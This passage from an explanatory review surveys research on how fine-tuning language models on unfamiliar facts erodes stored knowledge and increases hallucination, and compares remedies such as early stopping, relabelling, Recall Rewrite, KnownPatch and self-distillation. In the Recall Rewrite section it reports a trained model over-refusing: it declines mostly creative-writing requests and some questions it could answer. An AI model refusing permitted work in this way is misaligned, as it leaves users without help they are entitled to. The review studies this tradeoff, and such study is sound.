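The 7.4-point loss under standard fine-tuning is measured from the model's peak accuracy. Accuracy rose from 82.1% before tuning to 86.9% in the third epoch, probably because the model was learning to answer questions directly, then fell to 80.3% in the fourth epoch and 79.5% in the fifth. The loss from the peak is about 17 of the 229 questions, but the final model was only 2.6 points worse than the untuned one, or about six questions.

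The direction and the rise before the fall both match the controlled experiments. It is less certain that new facts are the cause, because the team did not train a comparison model on Alpaca with the unknown facts removed. Some of the late loss could be ordinary overfitting. The preference scores are also noisy. The same untuned model scored 37.8, 38.8 and 39.8% on three occasions, so the 1.8-point advantage of self-distillation over standard fine-tuning could be due to chance.

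The preference score for standard fine-tuning was highest in the fourth epoch, just after the model's accuracy on known facts had fallen. Choosing the stopping point by that score would have left accuracy on known facts 6.6 points below its peak, though less than 2 points below its starting level.

Porwal and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied the case where a company fine-tunes a model on its own material. They trained Llama-2-7B chat for four epochs on 1,260 questions and answers about the Lamini software library. They chose this library because the model had probably never seen its function names. GPT-4 judged 44% of the model's answers to test questions correct, another 38% correct but with unnecessary details, and 18% wrong. The answers averaged 86 words, almost twice the length of the reference answers.

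These figures measure how well the model learned the documentation, not whether the training made it hallucinate. Porwal and colleagues also found that the model's answers were weaker on the software than on common knowledge. Both sets of answers came from the fine-tuned model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training made it worse at common knowledge. The extra length may also predate the fine-tuning, since the researchers started from a model that Meta had already trained to hold conversations.

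Earlier results support conflicting predictions for such a company. Made-up function names that look unlike anything the model has stored might be as harmless to its ordinary knowledge as Kaplan's random identifiers were. But Dang and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts do more harm when they account for all the questions of one kind, as they likely would in software documentation. Asking the model the same general questions before and after fine-tuning would show which prediction holds for a particular dataset.

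### Larger systems and current practice

None of the studies in the table tested models close to the largest commercial systems. Dang and colleagues left models of 70B and above for later work, and the 70B models in the other two studies are versions of Llama-2, which dates from 2023. Kaplan and colleagues tested only models that do not reason at length before answering, and reasoning might hide some of the damage. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered roughly half of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, though they did not test facts lost through fine-tuning.

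Meta nevertheless built the finding into its training of Llama 3. In its 2024 report on those models, it cites the Google experiment for the principle that training after pretraining should teach a model to know what it knows, not add knowledge. Meta took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write questions about them and sampled the model's answers several times. Llama 3 then judged the answers against the original passage. Where the answers were informative but consistently wrong, Meta trained the model to decline the question. Like SliCK, this procedure samples answers repeatedly, but it goes beyond filtering out facts the model does not know by using them as training examples, much as Schulman had proposed.

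## Early stopping and other remedies, 2024 to 2026

Few developers can rebuild their training data around a model's knowledge, as Meta did for Llama 3. Most have a fixed set of examples, some containing facts the model doesn't know, and can only choose how to train on it. Early stopping is the easiest precaution, and Gekhman and colleagues recommend it over training for a fixed number of steps.

### How to stop early

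Before training, the developer sets aside a development set of questions of the same kinds as the training questions but about different facts. After each epoch, the developer saves the model's weights and measures its accuracy on the development questions. Once accuracy has fallen for several checks in a row, the developer stops training and restores the weights that scored highest.

It helps to choose development questions that the base model can already answer. PaLM 2-S did not know the answers to a third of the Google test questions, so a 15-point fall in accuracy on the rest would have lowered the overall score by only 10 points. Kaplan and colleagues tracked HighlyKnown questions separately, which made the fall easy to see. MaybeKnown questions are worth tracking too, since accuracy on them fell further.

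How often to check accuracy for early stopping depends on the number of updates in an epoch. In Kaplan's main run, accuracy on held-out facts peaked within the first two epochs, while in the Google experiment development accuracy usually peaked between the fifth and tenth. But Kaplan's epochs had 1,000 updates each and Google's had 48, and Kaplan's learning rate was five times as high. With a large fine-tuning set, the best stopping point may come before the first epoch ends, so it is safer to check every few hundred updates.

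Early stopping works because a model fits known questions much faster than unknown ones. Partway through training, it has learned the format and practiced recalling what it knows, but has fitted few of the new facts. Stopping then keeps the benefit and avoids much of the harm. In Kaplan's run, stopping at the peak would have kept accuracy on held-out known facts at about 93% instead of 78%.

### Where early stopping falls short

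A model stopped at its best epoch has not learned most of the new facts in its training set, so early stopping produces roughly the same model as deleting the unknown examples, as the filtered copies in the Google experiment showed. This suits a developer who didn't intend to teach the model those facts, but not one who did. Early stopping also can't make up for a training set with too few well-known facts, since the gap between training on popular and unpopular facts remained even when Ghosal carefully tuned the stopping point.

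Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when a fine-tuning set covers many tasks and performance on them peaks at different times. For example, a model might learn to give short factual answers in a few hundred updates but need far longer to learn to write code. Any single stopping point would then either leave the model undertrained on code or let it fit unfamiliar facts. Their experiment had only one task, so it could not test this.

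Kaplan's run on Alpaca comes closer to a test. Developers who train assistants usually choose the stopping point by the quality of the answers. Under ordinary fine-tuning, that would have meant the fourth epoch, just after accuracy on known facts had dropped. Kaplan and colleagues recorded that accuracy after every epoch for all three training methods:

| Epoch | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Attention layers only |
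|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.1% | 82.1% | 81.7% |
| 1 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 86.9% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 86.0% |

Stopping training based on quality therefore doesn't reliably preserve factual accuracy, so developers who care about both have to measure both. With the other two methods, explained below, the choice of when to stop hardly mattered, because factual accuracy stayed within about a point from the third epoch on.

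The best epoch for the kinds of question in the training set may also be the wrong one for other kinds. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven relations that were not in the training set, using stopping points chosen on the 12 trained relations, and they note that these were not necessarily the best for the other seven. Users ask about far more than the training set covers, so the development questions should also include kinds that are not in it.

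### Harm in the first epoch

Early stopping can only help if there is a good epoch to stop at. When Dang and colleagues trained on only unknown facts for one attribute, the loss on that attribute was already about as large after one epoch as after 20. The full set of losses, relative to a model that trained only on known facts, was:

| Epochs | Same attribute | Other three attributes | Separate set of real questions |
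|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 3% | 7% |
| 3 | 54% | 3% | 18% |
| 5 | 53% | 2% | 14% |
| 20 | 49% | 8% | 8% |

One epoch was only about 125 updates. By the 20th epoch the model had learned more than 95% of the unknown training facts, but this did not increase the loss on the affected attribute. The losses on real questions rose and fell with no clear trend, and they varied so much between attributes (standard deviations of roughly 5 to 11 points) that the differences between rows mean little.

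So harm can also occur early in training. Early stopping seems to depend on familiar examples of every kind of question, because the model learns from these before the stopping point. Here, there were no familiar examples for the affected attribute.

An average score can also hide this kind of damage. Three epochs of training with unknown birth years cut accuracy on birth years by more than half, but average accuracy over all four attributes was 45.3%, compared with 54.0% for the model trained only on known facts. Developers can catch this by scoring each kind of question separately.

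### Removing unknown facts or relabelling them

Filtering removes the need to find the right epoch to stop training, since the models trained on the filtered copies in the Google experiment barely lost accuracy with long training. The main drawback is that sorting the facts takes many answers per question and must be repeated for each base model. Exact match also works only for short answers, and Gekhman and colleagues note that filtering long answers would need another way to compare the model's answers with the text.

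Deleting the unknown questions also removes examples that could teach a model to say when it doesn't know an answer. Gekhman and colleagues instead kept every question in the half-unknown set and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know", much as Schulman had suggested in 2023. They then measured accuracy on the test questions to which the model gave any other answer.

Trained on the original answers, the model answered every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Trained on the relabelled answers, its accuracy was 61.8% at both points, and the share of questions it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%.

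The 61.8% and the 43.0% are not comparable, because the first leaves out every question the model declined. A model can raise that score simply by skipping hard questions. To put the models on the same footing, we can multiply accuracy by the share answered, which gives the outcome for the whole test set:

| Training answers and stage | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, best epoch | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
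| Original, after 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Relabelled, best epoch | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Relabelled, after 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 6.7 points at the best epoch and 4.4 points after 50 epochs. Over long training, the share of correct answers fell by 1.9 points with relabelling and 4.2 points without it. The relabelled model refused the questions it no longer answered correctly, and its share of wrong answers did not rise.

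The model refused some questions that the base model could answer. Only 33% of the test questions were unknown, so even if the model declined all of them, it also declined known questions amounting to at least 8.3% of the test set, or about one known question in eight. After 50 epochs it declined at least one in six. Many of these may have been WeaklyKnown questions, where the base model's preferred answer was wrong and declining is sensible. The team report only one mixture on one model, so the result doesn't show how the balance changes when a training set has fewer unknown facts.

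### Rewriting long answers to fit the model's knowledge

Real training answers often mix familiar and unfamiliar facts in a single paragraph, so a developer who deletes whole examples wastes a lot of good material. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, worked on individual claims instead. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, splits a training answer into small claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. It counts implicit knowledge too, so a request for a haiku requires the model to know that a haiku has three lines.
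2. For every remaining claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice.
3. GPT-5 mini compares these answers with the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

The team applied this to 3,468 English examples from Open Assistant, the collection that Lin and colleagues also used. The base model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights. In these examples, 79.4% of the claims that needed knowledge passed the test.

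They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning and three other ways of changing the answers. Lin's method trains on the base model's own answers to factual prompts. The method of Wu and colleagues (2025) deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. Evidence Rewrite takes the base model's own answers and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. The models then wrote biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The counts of wrong claims below are calculated from the team's percentages and rounded.

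| Training answers | Biographies declined | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Other subjects declined | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 |
| Model's own | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 |
| Low-probability claims deleted | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 |
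| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the wrong claims in the biographies, but also half of the correct ones, and the model declined to write biographies for half of the people. Deleting low-probability claims removed about a third of the wrong claims and almost none of the correct ones. Deletion is the better choice if coverage matters, although Becker and colleagues present Recall Rewrite as the strongest method.

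Their headline measure averages the share of correct claims per answer and counts a refusal as fully correct. On biographies it rose from 34.1 with the original answers to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite. Without the 252 refusals, the Recall Rewrite average works out at about 52, so less than half of the 42-point gain comes from more accurate writing. The refusals were mostly well placed, since almost all were about subjects on which the ordinary model made things up.

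Training on the model's own answers did not help in this experiment, although Lin and colleagues had found gains of 3 to 5 points on two of three tests. Their model had 70 billion weights and this one had 4 billion, so the smaller model's answers probably contained many more false claims for it to imitate.

To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the rewritten answers. Every version used the same prompts and had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

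| Known share of the claims | Biographies declined | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Raising the share of known claims in the training answers from none to half barely changed the share of the model's claims that were correct. The gain appeared only in the version with no unknown claims, as did most of the refusals, even though every version contained the same 302 examples of refusing. Perhaps these examples teach a model the limits of its knowledge only if the other training answers stay within those limits. When half of the claims in ordinary answers are unknown, the model learns to decline some unfamiliar questions and answer others confidently. The fully known version also had longer answers (16.5 claims on average, compared with 12.6 for the fully unknown one), and the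 team did not control for that.

Recall Rewrite also made the model decline more questions that have no answer, such as ones about invented concepts. Across three tests, the share it declined rose from 44–57% to 64–79%. But more of its refusals were mistaken, and in an instruction-following test it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average score on four general tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions was only 0.9 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

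A repeat on OLMo 3 7B gave smaller gains. The procedure needs ten answers from the base model for each claim and many calls to a stronger model. Becker and colleagues consider it more useful as a diagnostic tool than as a way to prepare large datasets.

### A late dose of known facts

Dang and colleagues kept the unknown facts but changed the order of training, adding some known facts at the very end. They tried this method, which they call KnownPatch, because they had found that training on known facts strengthens a model's attention to the person's name in a question.

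The tests of KnownPatch used the worst case, in which all the earlier training questions were about unknown people. Questions about known people made up the last 5, 10 or 20% of the data. One comparison model saw the same questions in shuffled order, and another trained on the same number of questions, all about known people. At 20%, KnownPatch brought accuracy on the invented biographies close to that of the all-known model, and accuracy on real questions slightly above it. Even at 5%, it did substantially better than shuffling. It also helped with attributes that the known questions at the end did not cover.

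The late questions were about people who weren't in the test, so they can't have retaught the model the test answers. The model must still have stored many of the facts it would otherwise have got wrong. This agrees with Palit's experiments, in which removing one component of the weight change brought back most of the old facts.

KnownPatch takes little work because the developer needs to find only a modest number of facts that the model knows, not sort the whole training set. The team measured accuracy on known facts and attention to names, but these measures don't show how many of the new facts a model still recalls after the patch. If the late questions weaken the new facts, the method has the same drawback as early stopping.

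### Learning the new facts without losing the old ones

Sometimes a developer wants the model to learn the facts in the training set. Becker and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is a poor way to do this and suggest retrieval or continued pretraining instead. However, Dang's team found that continued pretraining did severe damage when it involved many updates on question-and-answer text. For developers who still prefer fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation, which lets a model learn new answers but penalizes other changes in its predictions.

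Training has two stages. In the controlled experiment, the team first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy of this model, called the teacher, and continued training the original, called the student, on known and unknown facts together. The student's training objective was

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL( softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ) )

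L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The z values are the scores each model gives to possible next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The weight λ, set to 1, controls how strong the penalty is. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, sharpens both sets of probabilities, so the penalty concentrates on the most likely tokens.

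The two parts of the objective conflict on a new fact because the teacher gives the training answer a low probability. For example, the teacher might give the invented town Bergadena a 60% probability of being in Italy, 30% of being in Spain and 10% of being in Greece, when the training answer is Greece. In the simple case where λ and τ are both 1 and each answer is one token, the objective is lowest when the student averages the teacher's probabilities with the training answer, which gives Greece 55%, Italy 30% and Spain 15%. The student has learned the fact, since Greece now ranks first, while Italy and Spain keep their order and half of their probability. Ordinary training would keep pushing Greece towards 100% and the others towards zero. With τ at 0.5 the numbers change, but the student can still reach a compromise that ranks the new answer first.

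This fits the team's interference account. If lowering Italy's score for Bergadena also lowers it for Milan, then lowering it less does less damage. Another test supports the idea that the likeliest answers are what matter. In the experiment with 10,000 invented place names, the team applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 likeliest tokens at each position, which held 91 to 92% of the probability. The loss on held-out facts was about 3 points, compared with about 10 points when the penalty was applied to 76 random tokens or not used at all.

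The untouched base model was a poor teacher because it had not yet learned the format, and the student was held close to it. Copies from later epochs had already begun to forget old facts, and the student then forgot them too. A larger λ protected old facts better, but the student needed many more epochs to learn new ones.

Kaplan's team compared self-distillation with several alternatives on the same 16,000 questions. They reported LoRA and each method that penalizes weight changes at its best setting.

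| Method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | Accuracy on new training facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | (none) |

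Self-distillation retained nearly 13 points more of the known facts than ordinary fine-tuning and scored about one point lower on the new ones. It still scored 5 points below the model that was not trained on any new facts.

LoRA helped only a little in the experiments by Kaplan's team. Accuracy on known facts was 81.4% at rank 16 and 83.4% at rank 64, where the rank sets how many weights LoRA adds. Models trained with LoRA forgot more slowly than fully fine-tuned models but followed the same pattern. Ghosal and colleagues had found LoRA better than full fine-tuning, but they chose a stopping point for every run, whereas Kaplan's team trained until the model had learned the new facts.

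The penalties on weights did no better. Elastic weight consolidation, like the penalty above it in the table, pulls the weights towards an earlier copy of the model, but it penalizes changes more heavily for the weights that matter most for a sample of known facts. A much stronger version raised accuracy on known facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues explain that such penalties limit the size of weight changes regardless of which changes disturb the answers to old questions.

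Freezing part of the network works by preventing the model from learning new facts. When only its attention layers were updated, the 1.5B model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones. Early stopping would have preserved almost the same accuracy, 93%, but it requires finding the right epoch. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. Partial versions fell in between, and models that learned more new facts this way generally lost more old ones.

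The right layers to freeze may depend on the model. Kaplan and colleagues report that the 7- and 8-billion-weight models still learned enough new facts to cause forgetting when training updated all the attention weights. They had to train only one set of weights in the attention layers, such as those that compute the keys or the values. They give no figures for this, so a developer who freezes layers should check how many new facts the model is learning.

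Self-distillation worked better on the larger models, which kept about 95% accuracy on held-out known facts, compared with 85 to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was larger on MaybeKnown facts, where accuracy was 62 to 65% with self-distillation and 45 to 49% with ordinary fine-tuning. The 1.5B model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts did not improve.

The method needs a second copy of the model during training, which takes extra memory and computation. It doesn't always need sorted data; the Alpaca run used the raw examples. Kaplan's team counted a fact as learned if the model could answer the training question, so the 93.4% figure doesn't show whether the model could answer a reworded question or use the fact in a longer answer.
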